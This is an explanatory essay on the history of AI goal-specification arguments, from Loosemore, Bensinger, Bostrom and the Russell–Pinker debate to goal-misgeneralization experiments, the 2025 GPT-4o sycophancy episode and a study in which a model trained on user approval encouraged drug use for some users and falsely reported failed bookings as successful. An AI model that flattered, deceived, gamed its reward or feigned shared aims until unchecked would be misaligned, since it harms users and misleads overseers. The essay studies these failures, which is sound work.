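Unlike fixed goals, flexible ones can also drift. A machine that keeps revising its goals may begin with good ones and end with goals its designers would hate. Loosemore proposed to prevent this with massive contextual constraints. But then the constraints, and whatever process adjusts them, guide the machine's behavior as the goal did before. As one reader put it, if a machine can change its mind about what to value, the process by which it does so stays fixed. The designers then have to get that process right instead of the goal.

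Loosemore ended the 2014 paper with the optimistic prediction that a logical machine, if anyone built one, would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system, with the checking code in as secure a place as possible. In the IEET version, this happens while the machine is still an assistant to its designers, long before it has access to any dopamine. It recommends the change to make itself more stable, not because it shares human values. In the 2014 abstract, Loosemore predicted that the machine would "make itself safe", but in the 2015 version he said only that it would probably become safer.

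The prediction is partly reasonable. Flexible reasoning is useful for almost any goal, so a machine with a brittle logical core might well replace that core. It is harder to explain why the machine would promote the checking code. As Hibbard and Yudkowsky had agreed in 2002, a machine that can rewrite itself will judge each change by the goals it already has. A Nanny whose goal is a certain brain state in everyone will accept a redesign that makes it better at predicting people. It will reject one that lets them veto the drip, unless its goals already include respecting their veto. Loosemore expected otherwise because he saw a contradiction in the machine, but a machine can doubt its beliefs and keep its goal without contradicting itself.

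His forecast about architecture has held up better. He wrote in 2014 that real intelligence would come from systems more like neural networks than like logic, and today's language models are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine. Nobody writes a model's goals as a list of statements. Its knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, few of which mean anything individually, and context affects almost everything it produces.

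A typical language model produces each word through a fixed series of steps, whereas Loosemore's design lets its parts settle into agreement. The model also gets its dispositions from training towards a high score. Loosemore wanted to remove the single point of failure that an explicit goal creates. In a trained network, the score may be that point of failure, because it can reward the wrong thing just as Hibbard's recognizer could.

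## 2013 to 2019: The reply that a machine may know what was meant and not care

Loosemore's critics repeatedly replied that a machine could believe every protest and still carry on. Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, had made the best-known version of this argument in a September 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He was responding to Loosemore's claim that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also not know that a million amps would burn out its circuits.

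The essay begins with a parody of that reasoning. Someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for a world that fulfills their values, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher concludes that this disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence could not be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and it cannot hate its maker, since nobody built it to. The wisher has overlooked the possibility that a machine could understand the wish perfectly and not care what the wisher meant.

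Bensinger's argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence's world model includes what its makers meant, perhaps in more detail than they could give themselves.
2. The machine ranks its options by its goal. What its makers meant affects the ranking only if the goal refers to it.
3. The makers fixed the goal in the seed AI, the first, weaker system that people program and that then improves itself into a superintelligence. The seed could not yet understand them.
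4. The machine has no reason to exchange its goal for the one they meant, because the exchange would be a loss by the standard of the goal it has.

It follows that the machine can know exactly what its makers meant and still act against it. Hibbard and Loosemore had both insisted that a superintelligence would understand people. Bensinger grants this, and his argument doesn't depend on the machine mistaking a smiley for a face.

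### Why the superintelligence can't write its own seed

Bensinger compared the obvious remedy, telling the machine to do what people mean, with two other ways to give it good goals. Programmers could write human values into it directly, or program it to find out what people prefer and then satisfy those preferences. He thought that following people's meaning was no easier than either, and he listed seven objections to treating it as a simple solution.

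Most of them concern the difficulty of meaning itself. Understanding meaning may consist of thousands of separate problems with no common solution. A machine may have to understand human values before it can interpret requests that depend on them, in which case working on language first saves no work. Language might even be messier than values, or vary more from person to person.

A commenter who defended Loosemore answered that the builders of a general intelligence have to solve these problems anyway, because a machine that can't hold a conversation isn't generally intelligent. Bensinger replied that an alien species as clever as humans would probably fail to pass as human. He was right that a machine could be dangerous without understanding people. But designers can choose to build one that does, and once they have, the difficulty of language is no longer an objection.

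Bensinger's remaining objections do not depend on how hard language is. A machine that understands a request can still carry it out in many ways, and if it doesn't share people's aims, it may choose one they would hate. His main objection is that a superintelligence cannot help its makers write its seed, because it doesn't exist until they have written it. "Time doesn't work that way," he wrote. It could certainly work out afterward what they should have written, but what they did write determines whether it will use the answer.

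Programmers might instruct a seed AI to discard its goal and become friendly once it is intelligent enough to understand friendliness. They have to write this instruction before the AI understands the word, so they must also supply criteria by which it can recognize friendliness later. If those criteria are smiles and statements of approval, the resulting superintelligence will turn itself into something that produces them, even though it will know that the programmers wanted something else.

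Commenters looked for a way around this. One wondered whether people could confine the machine, perhaps in a kilometer-wide box near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and let it work on the problem there. Another thought people could ask it how to build a friendly machine and check its answer before using it. A critic replied that a machine able to give such advice could also predict what people would do with the advice, and would choose advice that served its own goal.

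Checking is a good safeguard when it is much easier than finding the answer. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if an untrustworthy machine found them. A design for a machine's goal is harder to check, because its faults may appear only in situations that nobody has thought of.

### One machine with two scores

A small example with invented numbers shows how a machine can know what its designers meant and not care. The machine is choosing between two plans. It can predict how strongly each will produce signs of happiness, and how highly its designers would rate each by their intended meaning of "happiness".

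| Plan | Signs of happiness | What the designers meant |
|---|---|---|
| Help people find friends and good work | 70 | 90 |
| Put a permanent contentment drug in the water | 95 | 5 |

Both columns are accurate. If an engineer asks which plan the designers would prefer, the machine can correctly answer that they would much prefer the first. But its goal is to produce signs of happiness, so it compares 95 with 70 and chooses the drug.

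Further study doesn't change what the machine chooses. When it was a seed, it may have understood people so badly that it expected the designers to give the drug 60. It has since read their novels and emails and lowered that figure to 5. It now understands happiness much better, but the corrected figure is in a column that it doesn't use to choose.

A goal could also combine the two columns. If the machine gives the designers' meaning a weight of *w* and the signs a weight of 1 − *w*, the drug is worth 95 − 90*w* and helping people is worth 70 + 20*w*. The machine will then help people if *w* is more than about 0.23, so in this case a moderate weight on the designers' meaning is enough for it to do as they wish.

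That margin disappears as the machine becomes more inventive. If it works out how to build mannequins that score 1,000 for signs of happiness and 0 for what the designers meant, it will build them unless *w* is more than about 0.91. A *w* high enough to make the machine reject the drug may therefore be too low to make it reject the mannequins.

### Bostrom on making people happy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a programmer who wants a seed AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a function that assigns each possible world a value in proportion to the happiness it contains. But no programming language has a word for happiness, and any other human terms used to define it would need definitions too. The definition must end in mathematical operations on the contents of computer memory.

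Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a result that satisfies a machine's goal but defeats the purpose of the people who set it. John Danaher's summary for IEET follows some of Bostrom's examples. A machine whose goal is to make people smile can paralyze their faces. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles directly, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

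Bostrom then supposed that the programmers had given the machine the goal "make us happy". It might implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of people's brains. A more efficient machine would copy their minds into computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of bliss and replay it endlessly. Bostrom expected readers to protest that a superintelligence must know that nobody meant this. He answered that it may well know, but that its final goal is "to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant". It would care what they meant only if that helped it achieve this goal, for example by letting it pretend to share their aim while it still needed their cooperation.

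This example is odd because if the endless minute is happiness, the machine has done exactly what the goal required, and if it isn't, the machine never had the goal of making people happy. Bostrom avoids the contradiction by defining happiness as a positive feeling, which makes the loop a success. The programmers chose this definition early, when they had no machine that understood happiness well enough to help them write a better one.

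### Whether a goal has to be separate from knowledge

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already defended the general principle behind these examples, his orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, illustrated the thesis with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

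The car's goal and its skill plainly come from different places, because somebody types in the address. In a machine that learns both, they may be more closely connected. Suppose the machine's goal always relies on its current concept of happiness. As it reads more novels and gets to know more people, that concept improves, and the goal improves with it without being replaced by a different one. Hibbard's 2001 machine could not improve in this way, because its recognizer never changed.

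The premise that a machine ranks its options by its goal is therefore almost true by definition. The goal can still draw on what the machine learns, but only if someone builds a connection between the two or training produces one.

Also, not every mind keeps its goals. Russell raised this as a puzzle in a recorded debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). People grow up to have different preferences from those they were born with, yet someone who wants to achieve their present aims has no reason to enter a process that will replace those aims. Presumably, children grow up without ever having chosen to.

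One philosopher, playing devil's advocate against Bostrom, was hopeful because machines will have to learn their final goals. The philosopher argued that nobody can write a really complex final goal into a machine in advance, and that learning a goal amounts to reasoning about it. A machine that reasons about what its goal should be does have a reason to revise it, but it needs some standard for the revision. One of Loosemore's readers pointed out in 2015 that a machine will rewrite a goal for being false only if it already gives truth a higher priority than the goal.

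### A goal that refers to something not yet learned

The commenter who defended Loosemore also attacked the premise about the seed. The commenter imagined a seed with only two goals, to understand English and to obey the instruction "be friendly". It wouldn't need a detailed account of friendliness, because it would work one out as its English improved. Since obeying the instruction was one of its goals from the start, it would care about whatever the words turned out to mean.

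A seed AI could have a goal that refers to what its makers mean before it knows what they mean. In the same way, a woman can leave her house to whichever grandchild first qualifies as a doctor, and her executor can carry out the will even if neither of them knew who that would be when she wrote it.

But the executor already wants to do what she intended, so he won't hand the keys to a grandson who has only bought a white coat. The seed AI needs something that would likewise lead it to do what its designers intended. "Do what people mean" and "get people to say you have done what they mean" fit a weak machine's experience almost equally well, so the problem of choosing between rules arises for obedience as it did for happiness. The commenter noted that people learn what makes others happy from general indicators such as smiles and approval. Bensinger replied that a superintelligence can seize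 control of those indicators, and that nearly all humans would also be dangerous if they had its power.

Bensinger also claimed that anyone who could make a machine reliably care about its makers' true intentions would have solved the whole problem of friendliness. The commenter disagreed, with some justification. Making a machine care about what people mean is a narrower task than writing down everything they value, and people could test the machine's progress while it was still weak. But the tests would have to distinguish real obedience from a convincing imitation, which is hardest when the machine understands what the testers are looking for.

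The order of development also matters, because Bensinger assumed that the makers would have to write the goal before any machine understood them. His premise about the seed would be false if they first built a machine that understood people well but was too weak to resist changes. They could then use its concepts to express a goal, either for that machine or for a more powerful successor. Somebody would still have to connect the goal to the right concept, so the distinction between knowing and caring would still hold.

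### Possible or likely

Bensinger expected capable machines to arrive before friendly ones, for three reasons. Far more people were working on capability than on friendliness. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal and friendliness for very few, so a machine with a slightly faulty design is more likely to stay intelligent than to stay friendly. Finally, intelligence can grow in small steps, whereas he thought friendliness was all or nothing. A machine that is slightly better than people at improving machines can build on that advantage, and its mistakes will have bad consequences for it.

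To support this last point, he wrote that a half-good machine that edits its own morality is at least as likely to become 40 percent good as 60 percent good. This is hard to reconcile with his premise that a machine has no reason to give up its goal. By that premise, a half-good machine should protect the good half of its goals, just as an indifferent machine would protect its indifference. Bensinger could answer that a young machine will make mistakes when it edits itself, but the risk should fall as the machine becomes more competent, and a half-good machine would have a strong reason to be careful.

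Bensinger's four premises refute the inference that a machine will do what people meant because it understands what they meant, which Hibbard and Loosemore needed for their arguments. But the premises contain no probabilities. A reader who discussed the essay with Loosemore in 2015 thought Bensinger had shown that a fairly specific kind of machine would behave as he described, but not that such behavior was universal or even likely. That seems right. Estimating how often machines will end up with the wrong goal requires knowing how people will build them and what goals that process tends to produce.

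### Pinker's objection and Russell's reply

In 2018 Pinker put the objection to a general audience in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He called the dopamine drip and smiley-face galaxy scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but wreaks havoc through simple misunderstandings. Pinker maintained that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence, and wrote that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

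Pinker had answered part of this himself earlier in the article, when he argued against people who expect clever machines to crave power: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bensinger's argument depends on the same distinction. Working out what someone intends takes intelligence, but whether one then helps depends on what one wants.

Russell made this reply in 2019, though he was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks had said that any program smart enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell answered that the program may be well aware of the problems but would not care about them, because they involve things that people value and its goal leaves out.

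Russell answered Pinker on a different point, the claim that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with serious risks. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, in the AI essay collection *Possible Minds*, similarly accused the prophets of disaster of ignoring the norms and institutions that control technology. Russell objected that a safety culture consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them, which is what he was trying to do.

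When the two men debated in a June 2020 Future of Life Institute recording, Pinker argued that the frightening examples all involve a machine with one goal. Engineers don't design even a car that way, he said, since they want it to go fast but also give it brakes and a muffler. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals adds up to a ranking of possible futures, and the people who wrote the list will have left something out. No list of human values mentions the color of the sky, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

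An optimizing machine will usually push to an extreme whatever its goals leave out. Suppose a machine plans how people spend their 100 waking hours a week, and its designers told it to value entertainment but forgot friends. Every hour with friends is an hour without entertainment, so the plan that best meets its goal includes no time with friends. If the designers add friends to the goal, the machine will take the time from the next thing they forgot, such as practicing the violin.

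Pinker's other safeguard was testing. Russell reminded him that Intel had tried its Pentium chip on billions of calculations without finding the fault in its arithmetic. Testing a superintelligence would be far harder, because the testers would have to simulate the world and all the ways the machine might use it. Pinker answered that the same complexity would also make a superintelligence harder to achieve, because it too would have to learn about an unpredictable world through slow experiments. This is a good argument against machines that can foresee everything, but a machine could be dangerous if it just foresaw more than its testers did.

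Russell also borrowed an example from the inventor Danny Hillis, who had compared the fossil fuel industry to a badly designed AI. In Russell's account, the industry pursues profit and ignores other human concerns, and the preferences of the people who work in it hardly affect what it does. Pinker thought the simpler explanation was that people like energy. The example does at least describe a system in which many people understand the harm but their understanding doesn't change what the system does.

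Russell and Pinker differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings and thought people would then either solve the problem or strongly restrict further development. Pinker agreed that a powerful machine with a single goal would be a menace, and he called Russell's case an excellent argument against telling such a machine to maximize human happiness. But he doubted that AI researchers needed the warning.

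### Treating the reward as evidence

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that people stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that must pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine learns about the objectives from what people do, including writing down a reward. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically as inverse reward design.

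Let *R* be the reward that the designers wrote, *E* the situations they had in mind when they wrote it, and *U* what they really want. The machine treats *R* as evidence about *U*:

P(*U* | *R*, *E*) ∝ P(*R* | *U*, *E*) × P(*U*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term P(*R* | *U*, *E*) is the probability that designers who wanted *U* would have written *R*. It is high if a machine that pursued *R* would have served *U* well in the situations the designers had in mind.

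Suppose the designers rewarded signs of happiness without having heard of a permanent contentment drug. In the situations they imagined, a machine that pursued those signs would have done about equally well whether the designers wanted the signs themselves or wanted people to live well. The machine therefore can't tell from the reward alone which they wanted. It would remain uncertain about this when it discovered the drug, whereas a machine with a fixed goal would take the reward literally.

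The two scores from the earlier table show how uncertainty changes the machine's behavior. If it thinks the designers are equally likely to have wanted the signs or the lives, the drug has an expected score of 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 5 = 50, and helping people has an expected score of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 80, so it will help people. If it can ask the designers first and then carry out whichever plan they want, its expected score rises to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 90 = 92.5, so it has a good reason to ask even if asking lowers the score by a few points.

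What the designers meant now affects the choice, because the goal refers to it. This design answers Bensinger's argument, but his point about the seed still applies, because people have to write the part that specifies who counts as a person, what counts as evidence, and how likely each possible *U* is before any evidence arrives. If they give the right *U* a probability of zero, the formula will keep it at zero whatever anybody does.

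Whether the machine asks also depends on how uncertain it is. Suppose asking lowers the result by 1 point and the machine assigns probability *p* to the designers having wanted only the signs. When it favors the drug, asking gains 85 × (1 − *p*) points on average, because a correction would raise the result from 5 to 90. Once *p* is above about 98.8 percent, that gain is less than the point lost by asking, and the machine will put the drug in the water without consulting anyone. This does no harm if the machine is right about what the designers wanted, but it can be wrong even when it is very sure.

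A machine might misjudge what people want by misreading what they do. Suppose a man sets his alarm for six so that he can go running, then goes back to sleep when it rings. He may want to run but be weak-willed in the morning, or he may want to sleep but like to think of himself as a runner. His behavior fits both accounts. To choose between them, the machine needs a theory of how people fail to do what they want. If that theory is bad, observing him on more mornings will only make the machine more confident in its mistake.

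People also want incompatible things. Russell said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knew in the field expected to put one universal set of human values into a machine, and that he considered it dangerous to try to give machines values at all. A machine that learns what each person wants does not need a single set chosen in advance, but it still has to decide what to do when one neighbor wants a party and the other wants to sleep.

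Russell himself raised the difficulty in the debate that people's preferences can change. Anything the machine does will influence them a little, and he said nobody knows which influences are reasonable. The contentment drug is an extreme case of such influence. Unless the machine's objective gives weight to what the violinist wanted before she took the drug, the machine can serve her preferences best by changing them. Hibbard had conceded in 2012 that his own design had this problem.

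## 2022 to 2026: What trained networks learn when their examples fit two goals

Smiles and happiness usually go together, so a machine trained on examples of both could end up pursuing either. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about which it would pursue, but they had no experimental evidence. Researchers have since trained networks on examples that fit two goals, then tested them in situations where the goals called for different behavior to see which one each network had learned.

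### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning. The network's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. But the coin was at the right end of every level, so "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward.

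The team, which published its work in 2022, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

The reward in this experiment was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes such cases from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. Hibbard's 2001 machine could have both faults. Its recognizer might reward smiles instead of happiness, and the machine might then learn to pursue something that usually accompanied the reward, such as crowded parties.

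It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent lacked the concept of a coin or had it and pursued something else. The agent has an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the actor kept running right all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, but these tests don't establish how well the network could recognize a coin.

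CoinRun therefore provides little evidence about Hibbard's claim that a superintelligence would understand happiness. The network had been trained on only one game. The result does refute the simpler idea that a learner with the right reward and plenty of skill must have learned the right goal.

In a second game, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. That choice was wrong if the designers wanted lines but right if they wanted yellow things, and the agent could not have learned from its training which they wanted.

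In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every one helped the agent earn rewards. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent had come to treat collecting keys as an end in itself, and Hibbard's machine might treat family life the same way.

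### How much variety is enough

Agents learn the intended goal if their training separates it from the alternatives often enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another group, reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

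Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explained why a few telling cases may not be enough. Suppose that scores in each level run from 0 to 1, and that the two goals conflict in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 point in each of these, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops a little short of perfection. If it accepts any agent within ε of the best score, it can accept this one whenever:

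α ≤ ε

This proves only that the agent may learn the wrong goal. The outcome also depends on the learner's inductive bias, as it did with the photographs of smiles. In two of the team's three maze games, ordinary training tended to produce the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished between the two goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to a network trained to recognize happiness. If one smiling person in a thousand is miserable, a network that relies only on mouths loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Its developers could easily mistake that loss for noise in the labels.

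The team's remedy is to have a second program search for the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. They measure this shortfall, called regret, as:

*G*(π, θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's way of playing, θ is a level, *V* is the expected score, and the maximum is over all ways of playing. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the second program gives it more of those levels. Impossible levels have no regret, because no way of playing would score higher, so the program does not prioritize them.

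With the most flexible search and an exact calculation of the best possible score, this method trained agents to pursue the intended goal in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. Without the exact calculation, it did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests, because high scores in the distinguishing levels were so rare that trial runs could not show how much better the agent might have done.

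Unlike adding smileys to the training data by hand, this method doesn't require the designers to know in advance which wrong goal to look for. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the levels that distinguish the two goals. That holds in the game, where the code can always check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. A similar search might well discover the contentment drug, but someone would still have to decide what reward it should get.

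### Faces that smile above the word "SAD"

Another approach is to have the learner keep several rules that fit its examples and find out later which one people meant. In 2022 the company Aligned AI released a test of this, called HappyFaces, which resembles Hibbard's recognizer. Each image contains a face with a word written across it. In the labeled images, the smiling faces all have "HAPPY" and the others all have "SAD". A second, unlabeled set also contains smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling ones with "HAPPY".

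An ordinary network might learn to read the word in each image, since it is more prominent than the facial expression. That would be a disaster in a machine meant to make people happy, because it could print the word instead. But if the designers wanted a program that reads text, using the expression would be a mistake. The training labels fit both purposes, so the test requires the program to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person can then choose between them by labeling a single image in which the word and expression conflict.

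The final test uses all four combinations equally often. A program that uses only the words will get every word and half of the expressions right, averaging 75 percent, so only scores above that are informative. The task is hardest when few of the unlabeled images are mixed. The best result Aligned AI reported at the launch was 92.5 percent, with 10 percent of the unlabeled images mixed. The average over proportions from 0 to 30 percent was about 90 percent.

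*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, one of the methods the company tested. The paper addresses practical failures, such as those of networks that check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. In one collection of X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin chest drain to treat it, so a network could learn to detect the drain and then miss the disease in patients who still needed treatment.

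DivDis trains one network with several outputs, or "heads". Each head learns to fit the labeled examples, and a penalty pushes the heads apart on unlabeled ones. Leaving out an optional term that stops a head from giving everything the same label, the training minimizes:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> error(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>) + λ Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *I*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>; *f*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Each head's error is measured on the labeled examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's on the unlabeled examples. The penalty is for dependence rather than agreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer would disagree completely while using the same feature. People then label the images on which the heads differ most, and the program keeps the head that does best. In tests where the misleading feature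 always matched the training labels, DivDis with four new labels beat two other methods that used 128.

The penalty also explains when DivDis fails. If half of the unlabeled faces are mixed, the word carries no information about the expression, so the right pair of rules has zero mutual information and incurs no penalty. If 10 percent are mixed, the word predicts the expression nine times out of ten. The right pair then shares about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, and the penalty pushes DivDis toward some other pair. If all of them are mixed, the two rules always give opposite answers and the penalty reaches its maximum. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) confirms this in a simple task, where DivDis found the true rule with balanced unlabeled data and missed it with fully reversed data.

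Keeping more candidate rules can also lower accuracy. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reports that the more a group of models disagreed, the less accurate they were on average, unless some other method selected the good ones.

### One answer from a person

Aligned AI later applied the idea to CoinRun (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). The team first trained an agent with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. An algorithm called ACE used the images the agent saved from those levels to construct two possible rewards, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at a picture of success under each reward and chose the right one, and the agent trained further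 on the chosen reward. The team tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | What it had from the new kind of level | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | Nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both rewards | Unlabeled images | 65.42% |
| ACE, pursuing the reward a person chose | Unlabeled images and one answer | 71.70% |

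The first row is the baseline, because any agent that keeps going right will run into many coins by accident. The standard agent beat it by less than 4 points and the best ACE agent by about 16. The ACE agent also turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, which is a modest result for a paper subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation". The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot readily check how it works.

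ACE is a small, working system similar to Russell's uncertain machine. One answer from a person could also settle the smiley case, provided that "happy person" was one of the two candidates. But in the case of the violinist on the contentment drug, the person choosing between the pictures may not know which is right.

A superintelligence would presumably notice without help that its training fitted two goals, since telling rival hypotheses apart is a large part of science. But ACE asks which goal is intended because its designers built it to treat the goal as an open question. A far more intelligent version of the standard agent could know what its designers wanted, as Bensinger's genie does, and still keep moving to the right.

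### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A game can check whether the agent has the coin, but chatbot developers have to rely on signs that people are satisfied, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

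OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Those other changes, including to the model's use of memory and newer data, came at the same time, so the effect of the clicks can't be separated from theirs.

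The episode resembles the machine with two scores, which chose the drug once the weight on what its designers meant fell too low. The fault was mainly in the reward, so this is closer to misspecification than to CoinRun. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged flattery, so ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation. There is also little reason to think the model couldn't tell flattery from good advice. But the episode doesn't prove that the model was pursuing approval as a goal, because training could have strengthened a habit of agreeing without the model ever representing thumbs-up ratings.

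Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were much the same signal that the model had been trained on, so the trial was likely to miss the same fault. Anyone who checked Hibbard's machine by asking whether people seemed happy would have the same problem.

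OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Hibbard had made the same choice in 2005, but that choice did not rule out the contentment drug. OpenAI could also restore the old model, whereas Yudkowsky's objection concerned a machine that people can no longer switch back.

### Training on simulated users

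Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested the effect of such feedback under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had trained to avoid harmful answers. It talked to users played by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

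In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they longed to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, but the user could not see the failure. Other users asked about politics or wanted advice on a risky decision. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also endorsed extreme political opinions and left out the dangers of risky choices.

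The researchers had arranged for harmful answers to earn approval, so training unsurprisingly produced some. More importantly, when only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while it continued to advise the other 98 percent properly. It did this even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible.

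This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model that pursued a sign of the intended goal even though it had the concept of the goal itself. The CoinRun agent may never have learned what a coin was, but this model could still give good advice and did so whenever good advice earned approval. It therefore behaved as intended with most users, and an average over all users would make it look safe. On standard tests for flattery and abusive language, it scored about the same as before the training.

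Two remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behavior improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The team also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

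The researchers also let a model write out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence that the model honestly misunderstood what is good for people, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. Williams and colleagues suspected that the model had learned in training to find excuses for whatever earned approval.

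The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large. But the users were all simulated, and the researchers called the setup for risky decisions unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make the behavior significantly worse. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of long-term plans like the one Yudkowsky feared, in which a machine behaves well until it can safely stop.

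The 2025 GPT-4o update avoided one of these limits because its feedback came from real people, but it produced general flattery, and OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users. Flattery has also outlasted that update. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic on how people ask its Claude models for personal guidance. Anthropic found flattering or overly agreeable behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, which it described as exceptions among the subjects it studied. The figures don't show whether training on people's approval caused this behavior. But in both subjects a pleasing answer is hard to check, and the person asking may be the only one who judges it.

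## 2023 to 2026: Language models that understand what people mean

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, which teaches it a great deal about people. They then train it to give answers that people rate highly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer most everyday ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant, even when they had worded a request badly.

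Matthew Barnett, a contributor to LessWrong, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this was evidence that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares had overestimated one of the difficulties of giving a machine good goals. All three replied that they had never expected understanding to be the obstacle.

### Between understanding and caring

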